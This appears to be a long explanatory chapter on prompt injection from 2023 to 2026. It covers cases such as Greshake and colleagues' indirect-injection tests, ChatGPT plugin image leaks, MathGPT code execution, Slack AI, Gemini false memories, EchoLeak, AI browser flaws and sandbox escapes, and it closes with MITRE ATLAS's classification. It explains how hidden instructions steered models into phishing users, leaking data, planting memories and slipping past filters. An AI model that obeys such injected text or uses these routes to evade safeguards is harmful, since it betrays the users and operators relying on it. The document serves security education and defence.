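Liu and von Hagen attacked a chatbot they were using themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described how an outsider could attack a chatbot through the material it read, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". The paper first appeared on 23 February 2023 as *More than you've asked for*, and a later version added tests with GPT-4.

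In their threat model, the attacker only has to put text where the application is likely to fetch it. The attacker has no access to the victim's account and never exchanges a message with the chatbot. The text takes effect when someone else uses the application, as with the doctored CV.

An attacker can publish the text on a web page and use search engine optimization to raise the page's ranking, or put the text in a software package that programmers download. If an assistant reads incoming mail, the attacker can email the text to it directly. The attacker can also trick users into pasting the text into a chatbot, for example by adding it to a passage they copy from a website.

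Greshake and colleagues likened indirect injection to backdoor poisoning, because in both attacks someone prepares material in advance that later changes how a model behaves for other people. Poisoning requires access to the training data or the model, but indirect injection takes almost no knowledge of the model and little technical skill, so the researchers expected it to be more attractive to criminals.

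### What the researchers tested

They tested three kinds of system. The first was a chat application they had built using either GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model. It had tools for searching the web, opening pages, reading and sending email, looking up addresses and storing notes. These tools returned only content the researchers had prepared and did not interact with the real world. The researchers also set the models to choose the most likely next token every time, so that others could reproduce the results.

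The second system was Bing Chat, which by then ran on GPT-4. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, it could read the open page if the user gave permission. The researchers hid their instructions in web pages stored on their own computers, so the public could not come across them. The third system was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type.

The researchers sorted the possible harms into six groups and demonstrated each of them.

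| Harm | What the demonstrations showed | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxed out the user's real name and offered a link that would pass it on | Own application, Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot told the user they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The chatbot recommended a harmful link | Bing Chat |
| | An email assistant forwarded the injection to the user's contacts | Own application |
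| Intrusion | The chatbot fetched new orders from the attacker's server, or picked up the injection again from its saved notes | Own application |
| | Text in a software package influenced code suggestions | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot gave false summaries, avoided a named newspaper and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | The chatbot timed out or ran useless searches | Bing Chat |

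In one Bing Chat session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. After learning that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" online community, with a code supposedly generated from the name. The injected instructions were to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but they didn't suggest any topics or techniques, so the model worked out the approach from a stated goal and the conversation so far.

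In the newspaper demonstration, Bing Chat also went further than the attacker's text. The injection told it not to use *The New York Times*. When the user asked about the newspaper, the chatbot said the newspaper had lost its credibility and searched for evidence. One article it cited was about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, which had nothing to do with the claim. A user who saw the citation but didn't read the article would have been reassured.

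Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page. Microsoft had apparently filtered what the user typed and what the chatbot replied, but not the outside material.

### Demonstrations without rates

The most alarming results came from the researchers' own application, where an injection spread by email, received instructions from a remote server and persisted into a new session. These tests showed that a model with such tools would use them for an attacker, but not that any product on sale in early 2023 would have allowed it. The theft and fraud demonstrations against Bing Chat usually ended with a link that the user had to click. The researchers played the user themselves, so nobody knows how many real users would have clicked.

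The attack on GitHub Copilot was the weakest. It worked in small examples but was much less effective inside larger programs. Copilot selects which pieces of a programmer's files to include in the model's prompt. Its selection method was secret, so the researchers could not tell how often a planted comment would be included.

Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates. They explained that a rate would depend on what the user asked, how the conversation developed and how convincing the model was, and left that work to others. They noted that many of their injections worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little care was needed. Perez and Ribeiro had calculated percentages a few months earlier, which was possible because each of their attacks had one input and one output that a program could check.

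The Bing Chat tests also did not include getting the search engine to choose the prepared page, which a real attacker using web search would have to do first. The researchers opened the page themselves. They thought getting it chosen was feasible and pointed to people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages, but they did not try it because a public injection could have affected other users.

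They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but admitted it was unclear whether this counted as a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer a language model. They also put a demonstration online, which Willison (2023) linked to on 1 March. The attack worked when a user chatted with Bing while the prepared page was open, even if the user didn't ask about the page. Greshake later noted on the demonstration's page that Microsoft was preventing Bing Chat from reading anything hosted on GitHub Pages, a free web-hosting service. Attackers could still place injections elsewhere on the web.

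Filtering instructions out of retrieved text is hard. A filter model that is good at understanding instructions might itself follow them, as Buono had shown the previous autumn. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a simpler model, not trained to follow instructions, would be less likely to do so but might miss an injection written in code. A supervisor that never saw the outside text could catch some scams, but it could not detect a false summary without comparing it with the source.

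### ChatGPT's leaking images

Greshake and colleagues could not test ChatGPT's plugins because they had no access to them. Roman Samoilenko noticed a leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, found it independently a few days later. Rehberger's post *ChatGPT Plugins* showed how a malicious website could use the leak to steal a user's chat history.

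An attacker could inject instructions through any page that a plugin fetched for the user. Rehberger used WebPilot, a plugin that reads and summarises web pages. ChatGPT displayed images automatically, and a browser has to request each image from the server that stores it. An injected instruction could make that request carry a summary of the conversation to the attacker's server, without the user clicking on anything. The leaked conversation could include things the user typed long before opening the page. The attacker did not need to own the page, because a comment posted on someone else's site could contain the instruction.

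Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 April. After some discussion, OpenAI replied that displaying images in this way was a feature and that it planned no changes. Each part of the design was reasonable on its own. People want to see images in a chat, and before plugins an attacker would have had to persuade the user to paste the malicious text. Rehberger had warned OpenAI that plugins would remove that obstacle.

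OpenAI introduced a partial fix in December, more than eight months after the report. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how the ChatGPT website began using an OpenAI service to check whether an image's address was safe before loading it. Rehberger's quick tests found that small amounts of text could still get out, though more slowly and noticeably than before. The iPhone app did not yet have the check. OpenAI had not published its criteria for a safe address, so outsiders could not judge how much protection the fix gave.

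### A maths tutor that ran code

The attack on MathGPT, a public website that answered maths questions with GPT-3, needed neither a plugin nor a hidden web page. Language models of that generation were unreliable at exact arithmetic but fairly good at writing programs, so the developer had GPT-3 translate each question into a Python program. The server then ran the program and showed the user both the code and the answer.

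This design meant that a user who could influence GPT-3's output could influence what the server did. MITRE records that on 28 January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp got GPT-3 to write programs unrelated to the question, and the server ran them. The programs gave Stumpp access to the server's environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep passwords, and to the secret key MathGPT used to pay for GPT-3. Stumpp also made the application unresponsive.

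An attacker with the key could have used GPT-3 at the developer's expense until the budget ran out. Stumpp instead reported the exposure to the MathGPT team and Streamlit, whose platform hosted the application. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they replaced the key and began to filter certain prompts. The replacement made the exposed key useless, but the filter was weaker because an attacker could reword the request.

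In early February Willison quoted a post in which Stumpp described reading the key of an unnamed "very well known GPT-3 application". Stumpp explained that whenever a program directly executes part of a model's response, a malicious user can run practically any code. Programmers had long known not to execute text from a stranger, but because MathGPT's text came from GPT-3, it was easier to overlook that a stranger had effectively written it.

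### A car for one dollar

The most widely shared case of the year, and probably the least serious, involved the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California. In December 2023 people discovered that it would talk about almost anything. The company Fullpath had built it on ChatGPT and supplied similar chatbots to hundreds of dealerships. The Autopian, a car news site, credits Chris White as apparently the first to find the flaw. White's screenshots showed the chatbot writing a program to solve equations in fluid dynamics, and another user got it to recommend a Ford.

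Colin Fraser pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The Decoder reported that it cut the price of a used Chevrolet from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a weekend at a luxury resort. Chris Bakke then got the chatbot to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, in what it called "a legally binding offer".

The chatbot's offer was not binding, according to Futurism, and no report describes an actual sale. Fullpath shut down the chatbot on the Watsonville site. When The Autopian tried Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the first posts, they refused any question that was not about cars, so its reporters could not prove that the screenshots were genuine. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horowitz, said its records showed that most people who tried to make the chatbot misbehave had failed. The Autopian reported more than 3,000 attempts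 over one weekend, so even a low success rate would have produced many screenshots.

Fraser's method resembled von Hagen's with Bing Chat in that both users claimed an authority they did not have. Neither chatbot could check the claim, because it had only the text of the conversation.

### What each application could reach

The four cases can be ranked by what an attacker gained that an ordinary user would not have had.

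| Case | Attack | What the attacker gained | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet chatbot | Direct | Embarrassing replies | A chat window |
| Bing Chat, "Sydney" | Direct | The developer's hidden rules | A system prompt in the same text as the chat |
| ChatGPT with plugins | Indirect | Another person's conversation | Outside pages, and images loaded from any server |
| MathGPT | Direct | Control of code on the server, and a secret key | A server that ran the model's output |

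The table ranks the cases by access. Ranking them by the number of people at risk would put ChatGPT last in the table, because it had more than 100 million users. MathGPT was a small demonstration site whose developer stood to lose some money. The damage was slight in all four cases because those involved were researchers, students and pranksters. MITRE created its ATLAS entry for MathGPT in March 2023 and its entry for the ChatGPT leak that October, and it classes both as exercises.

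In these cases, severity did not depend on how advanced the model was. The most serious effect was on MathGPT, which used GPT-3, a less advanced model than the GPT-4 used by Bing Chat. The Chevrolet chatbot and the leaking plugins both relied on ChatGPT, but the chatbot produced a joke while the plugins exposed private conversations. But four well-publicised cases are too few to isolate a cause, and they differ in other ways, including who attacked whom.

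Rehberger's further experiments come closer to a fair comparison, because the chatbot and the entry point stayed the same and only the connected services changed. He first had ChatGPT read a prepared web page with the travel company Expedia's plugin installed. The page made ChatGPT search for flights, which wasted a little of the user's time. He then tried a plugin from Zapier, a company that links online services. Users could give this plugin access to their email, and a web page got ChatGPT to fetch the latest message and send a summary of it to an outside server.

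On 19 May, Willison called this the first working demonstration he had seen of private data theft through ChatGPT plugins. According to Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm such actions. The confirmation had to be authenticated, because an injection could otherwise have told ChatGPT to approve the action itself.

Zapier's fix protected only its own plugin. OpenAI added a rule that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Rehberger found that its reviewers did not seem to enforce it. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reported 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth, a standard that lets people give one service access to their account on another. Rehberger tested a few of these and found more plugins that an injection could trigger, in some cases to steal secrets or run code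 on remote machines.

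## Flaws researchers reported in assistants and agents, 2024 to 2026

Each user had to install ChatGPT's plugins individually. By the summer of 2024, companies were selling assistants to whole workplaces, with the staff's messages and files already connected. Security firms examined these products and usually told the vendor their findings before publishing them. Most firms tested accounts they controlled, so their reports show what an attacker could have done to customers, but not whether anyone did.

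### A private key in Slack

Slack AI answers questions about messages in Slack, a workplace messaging service. It searches the user's private channels and every public channel in the company's workspace, including those the user has never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how a colleague could exploit this search to steal data from a private channel they could not open.

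In the security firm's test, the victim had stored an API key, which works like a password for programs, in a channel with no other members. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel that nobody else had joined. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, both messages entered the prompt, and the answer included a link that looked like a login request. Clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker.

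The victim had to ask a question and click a link, but had little reason to be suspicious because Slack AI cited only the victim's own channel and the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results. Slack AI did cite the attacker's message in a second test, so users could not rely on its citations to show where an answer came from.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because any member of a workspace can search its public channels and this was "intended behavior". The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the stolen key came from a private one. PromptArmor attributed the reply to how new and poorly understood prompt injection was, and published its findings. Slack announced a patch the next day, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider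 phishing*.

The attacker had to be an insider, as SC Media's headline suggests. PromptArmor thought outsiders might already be able to attack too, because on 14 August Slack AI had also begun to read uploaded files, and an employee might upload a doctored PDF from a stranger. The firm had finished its tests before the change, so it had not tested this. It described no victim outside its own test.

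An attacker can change an assistant's answer without access to private data or a click from the user. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that text hidden on a web page could alter the answer ChatGPT's search tool gave when a user asked about the page. In the newspaper's tests, invisible text could turn an assessment favourable even when the page contained negative reviews, so a seller with bad reviews has a commercial motive to try the attack. Greshake and colleagues had obtained false summaries from Bing Chat in much the same way almost two years earlier.

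### False memories in Gemini

A chatbot normally starts each conversation without any text from earlier ones. A memory feature changes this by saving notes about the user, such as their age or workplace, and adding them to later prompts. An injection usually stops working when the conversation that contains it ends, but if it makes the chatbot save a false note, that note can influence answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the document that contained the injection.

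Microsoft (2026) explains that an attacker has to succeed in a single prompt if the system has no memory, but can attack in stages if it does. The injection then causes harm in a different context, where defences are often weaker and investigators have more trouble finding the cause.

Johann Rehberger, who had found ChatGPT's image leak, planted false memories in the chatbot in September 2024. Google and other developers then restricted automatic changes to memory, according to Techzine. In February 2025 Rehberger published a way around Google's restriction in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* on Embrace The Red.

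Gemini would not normally use its memory tool while processing an untrusted document. Rehberger uploaded a document with hidden instructions to save false information after the user's next reply, then asked for a summary. When he replied, Gemini treated the reply as a request to save the information. When Rehberger later asked how old he was, Gemini gave the planted answer, 102.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low, because the user had to take part and Gemini displayed a notice whenever it saved a memory. Rehberger acknowledged the notice and agreed that the attack partly relied on tricking the user. But he thought it would be easy to get someone to continue a conversation, and that false memories could do them significant harm. He also expected hidden instructions to become harder to spot as models handled longer texts. The two assessments are compatible,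 since a flaw that poses a small risk across millions of users can still be serious for the few whom an attacker selects.

Rehberger had reported the memory flaw in December 2024 and the delaying technique more than a year earlier. Google responded to the earlier report by restricting the links Gemini could display, because an attacker could use them to send data out. According to Techzine, Google then took no further steps against the technique. It therefore remained available for attacks that did not need to send data out.

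Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving a memory. He had altered his own account, using a subscription he bought for the test.

### EchoLeak, an attack by email

On 11 June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. An outsider with no account at the company and no malicious software could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click, as Slack AI's victim did, or reply, as Gemini's did. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and the CVE register lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

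Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described the flaw based on interviews with Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder. The attacker sent an innocent-looking email containing instructions for Copilot, which scanned the user's mail in the background. Copilot followed the instructions, searching internal files for sensitive information and concealing where the instructions had come from. The attacker could reach emails, spreadsheets and chats.

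Security specialists call an attack "zero-click" if the victim does not have to open a message or click on anything. The term comes from attacks on mobile phones, and the victim's software may still be active during such an attack. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own report, groups Copilot with chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation, so an employee could presumably bring the attacker's email into the prompt by asking Copilot an ordinary question.

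Microsoft had built several safeguards against attacks of this kind. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), who were not involved in the discovery, examined why these safeguards failed. A classifier was supposed to recognise injected instructions in incoming material, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and a content security policy limited the servers that the user's browser could contact, but Aim found a gap in each.

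Reddy and Gujral explain that with only the first two gaps, the victim would still have needed to click a link. The third removed the need for a click because browsers load images automatically, which is also how conversations leaked from ChatGPT in 2023.

EchoLeak was much harder to find than the early attacks on GPT-3 because an attacker had to get past all the safeguards. Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, but once they had a combination that worked, the attack took one email.

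Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which tried to fix it in April and discovered related problems in May. Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had finished. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix, and said the delay was partly because the flaw was new and the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it.

Microsoft thanked Aim, said that customers did not need to do anything, and told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any of them. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reported no evidence of malicious use, and gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Copilot hid the source of the instructions, so customers would have had difficulty checking whether they had been affected and had to rely largely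 on Microsoft's assurance.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection in a production system. "Real-world" means that companies were using the product, and does not imply that criminals had exploited the flaw. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, regarded it as an extended variant of a data theft that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT also sent the data without a click, but it began only when a user had ChatGPT open a particular page. With EchoLeak, the attacker could choose a victim and send them the text, needing only their email address.

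Aim introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for the underlying weakness, in which a model accesses or reveals data it should not handle. Like David C, Gruss traced it to the lack of separation between instructions and data. He expected the flaw to affect other agents and said he would be "terrified" to deploy one. Aim benefits from such fear because it sells protection for these systems.

Microsoft closed the route of attack that Aim had found. Reddy and Gujral recommend broader changes, including provenance-based access control, in which an assistant's permissions depend on the origin of the text in its prompt. This resembles the remedy that Willison and Bista had discussed, and it makes the assistant less useful in the same way.

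### Agents that answer strangers

Two months after EchoLeak, the security firm Zenity presented a collection of attacks called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat conference. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* lists six affected products, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Salesforce Einstein and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Zenity had used Copilot Studio to create a customer-service agent as a target.

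According to MITRE's record, this agent read customers' emails, looked up their previous dealings with the company and passed each request to a suitable consultant. Zenity's researchers emailed its inbox and got it to send back customer records. The agent handled the mail by itself, so no employee had to act. Microsoft's fix stopped the researchers' prompts from working, though MITRE warned that others might still work. The target was Zenity's own, so the demonstration did not harm a real company's customers.

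EchoLeak depended on an unintended way of sending data out, while the customer-service agent could already send email. The agent needed both that ability and access to the records to do its job. Its developer could not remove any part of Willison's lethal trifecta without making the agent less useful.

Researchers also showed in August 2025 that a single document could make ChatGPT leak data from a connected Google Drive without any action by the user. OpenAI mitigated the problem after the researchers reported it. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI-related harm, classes this as an incident. Its AI-written explanation for the classification describes a demonstration and what an attacker could have done, but identifies no victim. Counting the monitor's incidents as actual thefts would therefore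 overstate the number of thefts.

### Browsers that act for their users

An AI browser is a web browser or browser extension in which a model reads pages and can click and type for the user. It has the lethal trifecta from the start because it is often signed in to the user's accounts, reads pages written by strangers, and can send data out by filling in a form.

In August 2025 Willison wrote that he strongly expected browser extensions of this kind to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. Two days later Anthropic announced one, Claude for Chrome, as a preview for invited users. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited the company with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. Anthropic warned that attackers could hide instructions in websites, emails and documents.

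In November 2025 Rehberger reported several vulnerabilities in Antigravity, Google's programming environment with an agent that can use a browser. Willison noted that Google already publicly listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as "known issues" that it was working to fix. Google therefore would not pay researchers for reporting them. Companies commonly refuse to pay for flaws they already know about, but listing a flaw does not protect users while they wait for a fix.

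In June 2026, the security firm LayerX got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safeguards and leak login credentials, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, attributed four disclosures about AI agents, made within roughly ten days that July, to one shared flaw, but they had less in common than this suggests. One described a flaw in Claude for Chrome, and another described a way to plant false memories by email. The third concerned a model with a planted backdoor, which is poisoning and not prompt injection. The fourth was a count of changes to the services that agents use and did not involve an attack.

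By then Anthropic was offering Claude for Chrome in beta to all paying subscribers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that earlier in the year the company had fixed a flaw that let any website insert prompts unnoticed. In late April LayerX reported a second flaw, ClaudeBleed, which let another browser extension give Claude instructions. Claude for Chrome accepted anything that came from the claude.ai website without checking which program had sent it. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside programs to nine ready-made tasks.

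Manifold Security found that a second extension could still start these tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Claude for Chrome was supposed to wait for the user to click, but it did not check whether a person or a program had made the click. The attacker could not change a task, for instance to forward the mail.

The attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious extension that can run on claude.ai, which makes it harder to arrange than an attack by email. In the default mode, the user must also approve the task before Claude reads anything, but turning on "Act without asking" removes this step. Manifold therefore rated the severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

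Manifold reported this flaw on 21 May, along with a second one that let Claude's side panel start without its permission checks. Anthropic closed both reports. It said the forged click belonged to the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the second finding as informational because only its own extension used the setting, and only for tasks the user had already allowed to run unattended.

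According to TechRadar, Manifold replied that the panel accepted the setting from any source. An outsider could not reach the setting at the time, but if a later bug exposed it, a forged click could give silent access to a user's accounts. Anthropic was rating what an attacker could do with the current version, while Manifold also considered what one further mistake would make possible. The extension had already had several flaws, so Manifold had reason to expect another.

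The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July, eight releases after the one Manifold had first tested, and found both weaknesses still there. Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July. The Hacker News mentioned no victims.

The flaw is a borderline case of prompt injection. Manifold classifies it as indirect injection, but the attacker only triggers a prompt that Anthropic wrote. The error was in the extension, so the result was the same with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, and training a model to recognise malicious instructions would not have helped. In September 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

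### Memories planted by email

Rehberger's attack on Gemini had two weaknesses: the user had to reply, and could see a notice that Gemini had saved something. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether one email could plant a false memory without a reply or a visible notice. They studied personal agents, which run for long periods, keep notes about their owner, handle email and files, and can check the inbox on a schedule while the owner is away.

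The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible reply did not reveal this, and the memory affected what the agent did in a later session. They tested agents on a real email server, with the malicious message among ordinary ones. The planted memories were either false facts or false preferences.

| Agent and model | Test cases | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
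|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 56 | 49 | 87.5% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 56 | 40 | 71.4% |

These are high rates for an attack that had to meet all three conditions. Zhang and colleagues also found that the attack still worked against several kinds of defence. They assumed that owners do not routinely inspect their agent's memory or watch each tool it uses. That seems realistic for most people, but someone who did read the notes might find the false one. The rates apply only to these test cases and to two models that their makers have since replaced, so they do not measure the risk to an average user.

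An attack that persists is harder to undo. If a user deletes the malicious email, the saved note remains, much as a poisoned spam filter keeps its error until someone retrains it. But a note is easier to remove than an error in a trained model, provided the owner knows which note to delete.

### From one tool to the next

An injection can also spread through an agent's tools, which may give the attacker access to a service or program that the original text could not reach. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with an email assistant they had built, which passed an injection on to other people. By 2026 researchers were finding comparable flaws in products on the market.

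One flaw was in Kiro, Amazon's programming environment with a built-in agent. According to Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), researchers at the security firm Intezer showed that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro change its own list of tools and start one that the attacker controlled. That tool ran on the programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions. Amazon fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-10591, in July.

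Adversa AI, which sells security services, also describes a study of seven sandbox escapes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. A sandbox is the restricted environment in which a coding agent is supposed to work. The agents usually escaped by writing a file inside the sandbox that a trusted program outside it later ran, rather than by breaking through a restriction directly. A developer who checks only what the agent is allowed to do would miss this route.

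Attackers can also use connectors, which link ChatGPT and similar assistants to other services. The security firm Radware found a series of flaws in ChatGPT, named ZombieAgent, that made such attacks possible. In *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*, BeyondMachines advised users to limit the data available through connectors and to turn off memory if they did not need it, so that an injection could not persist.

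In July 2026 Zenity disclosed AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies use to automate work. An employee who clicked on a manipulated link would unknowingly create an agent under their own account. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) explains that this agent had the employee's access and ran with approvals switched off. It checked for instructions from the attacker every five minutes, so a single click gave the attacker continuing access to every service the employee had connected.

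The Decoder reported that Zenity considered AgentForger a development of cross-site request forgery, an older web attack in which a link makes the victim's browser perform one unwanted action. AgentForger began with a link rather than text hidden in a document, but like a successful injection, it made an agent use one person's permissions on another's behalf. OpenAI fixed the flaw.

An agent can gain tools after a company has approved it, even without an attack. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37 percent, changed. Together the connectors gained 1,686 tools. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it, and some of these could send email.

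By the end of the period, 283 connectors were also adding their own instructions to the model's prompt. Most of these instructions helped the agent use the connector, but they gave another outside party a way to influence the agent. PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors such changes, did not report that anyone had exploited them. A company may have judged a connector safe because it lacked one part of the lethal trifecta, but an update can add that part, often without notice or a new request for consent. During the study, Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, and the new ones could invite people to channels and edit or delete messages.

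## How MITRE ATLAS records prompt injection beside evasion and poisoning

Security firms have published their findings under names such as EchoLeak, AgentFlayer, ZombieAgent and AgentForger. These names do not show which attacks share steps. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which began in 2020 with evasion and poisoning, gives each step a standard name and number. A company can then compare an attack on Copilot with one on ChatGPT even if the firms that found them described them differently.

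### What a record contains

Each technique entry in ATLAS describes one means of attack, such as prompt injection. MITRE links it to at least one tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at that stage of the attack, and to the kinds of system it affects: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI, or a company's ordinary computers. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, each technique has a number beginning with AML.T, and some have sub-techniques for particular variations. Mitigations have their own entries, and for each technique a mitigation might help against, MITRE adds a sentence explaining how.

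A real attack usually combines several techniques. The ChatGPT plugin leak of 2023 began when the chatbot opened a page containing an injection (the technique Drive-by Compromise, under the tactic Initial Access). ChatGPT then followed the instruction on the page (LLM Prompt Injection, under Execution), and an image request carried the conversation to the attacker's server (LLM Response Rendering, under Exfiltration). The injection was only one step, and a defender could have prevented the theft by blocking any of the others.

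Since September 2025 MITRE has also given each technique a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for that version, defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked on a realistic system, in a demonstration or a red-team exercise (an authorised test attack).
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

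The label describes how strong the evidence is that attackers can use a technique, not how often they use it or how much damage they do.

Each ATLAS case study records a complete attack. It classes the attack as an incident or an exercise and lists the attacker, the target and the date. For the altered ransomware files on VirusTotal, MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and McAfee as the reporter. The type can mislead, because an incident need not involve a criminal. MITRE classes the Clearview AI case as an incident, although it identifies the people who got into the company's code as researchers at spiderSilk.

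### The entry for prompt injection

MITRE created the entry for LLM Prompt Injection, AML.T0051, on 25 October 2023, thirteen months after Goodside's tweets. It added entries for jailbreaks, leaked data and the extraction of system prompts the same day. MITRE expanded the catalogue with Microsoft's help and drew on cases from that year, including the plugin leak and PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers altered a language model to return false facts. MITRE had already recorded the attack on MathGPT in March, seven months before it added prompt injection to the catalogue as a technique.

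MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines the technique as crafting malicious prompts that make a language model "act in unintended ways". The attacker often wants the model to ignore some of its original instructions and follow the attacker's instead. This definition is broader than Willison's because it does not require an application that combines a developer's instructions with someone else's text.

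The entry has three sub-techniques. In the direct form, the attacker is a user of the model. In the indirect form, the model takes in the attacker's text through a separate channel, such as a website or database, and the target may be the user. Both have been in the catalogue since October 2023. The third, Triggered, applies only to agents. A user's action or an event in the victim's systems sets off the injection, which may have been in those systems for some time.

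MITRE listed Triggered among its September 2025 additions, but the later data file gives its creation date as 4 November. The September release also included new entries for agents, which MITRE developed with the security firm Zenity.

The Triggered sub-technique overlaps with the other two because it describes when an injection takes effect, while they describe how the text reaches the model. Zenity's attack on a customer-service agent fits both Indirect and Triggered, since the agent read the attacker's text in an email and the email's arrival started the agent. Anyone counting cases by sub-technique would therefore need a rule for attacks that fit more than one.

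MITRE places all three forms under Execution, a tactic it describes as running malicious code. This makes sense if an English instruction to a language model serves the same purpose as code in an ordinary attack. MITRE also describes prompt injection as a possible means of initial access, but does not list it under the Initial Access tactic. It has separate entries for delivering the text. Drive-by Compromise covers websites, and Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application covers email, shared documents and support tickets. The separation helps defenders because a mail filter can stop the text from arriving, while training the model better can only affect what it does with the text.

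Other entries describe refinements that researchers had already used. Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, which MITRE added in November 2025, covers the method Rehberger had used on Gemini's memory. MITRE also has entries for hiding an injection from readers, manipulating an answer's citations, and injections that spread by making a model copy them into its output.

### Jailbreaks and several kinds of poisoning

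The entry for jailbreaks, AML.T0054, covers getting a model to produce output that its developer meant it to withhold. MITRE lists it under Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation and labels it Realized. It includes changing the weights of a downloaded model to remove its refusals, which involves no prompt. Willison would presumably welcome the separate entry, but it overlaps with direct prompt injection. MITRE's description of direct prompt injection also mentions generating harmful content, which is what most jailbreakers want.

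The word "poisoning" has spread further. In the first catalogue it meant tampering with training data or a model, but MITRE now also uses it for attacks on material that a finished model reads:

- RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070, March 2025) means putting content where a retrieval system will index it. The content may be false information or an injection. PromptArmor's message in a public Slack channel is an example of the method.
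- AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080, September 2025) means changing what an agent carries forward. Its two sub-techniques are Memory, for notes that last across conversations, and Thread, for instructions that stay active in a long conversation.

MITRE lists both attacks under Persistence, as it does the poisoning of training data, and labels both Demonstrated. But neither attack changes the model itself, so repairing the damage is more like dealing with prompt injection than fixing a poisoned spam filter.

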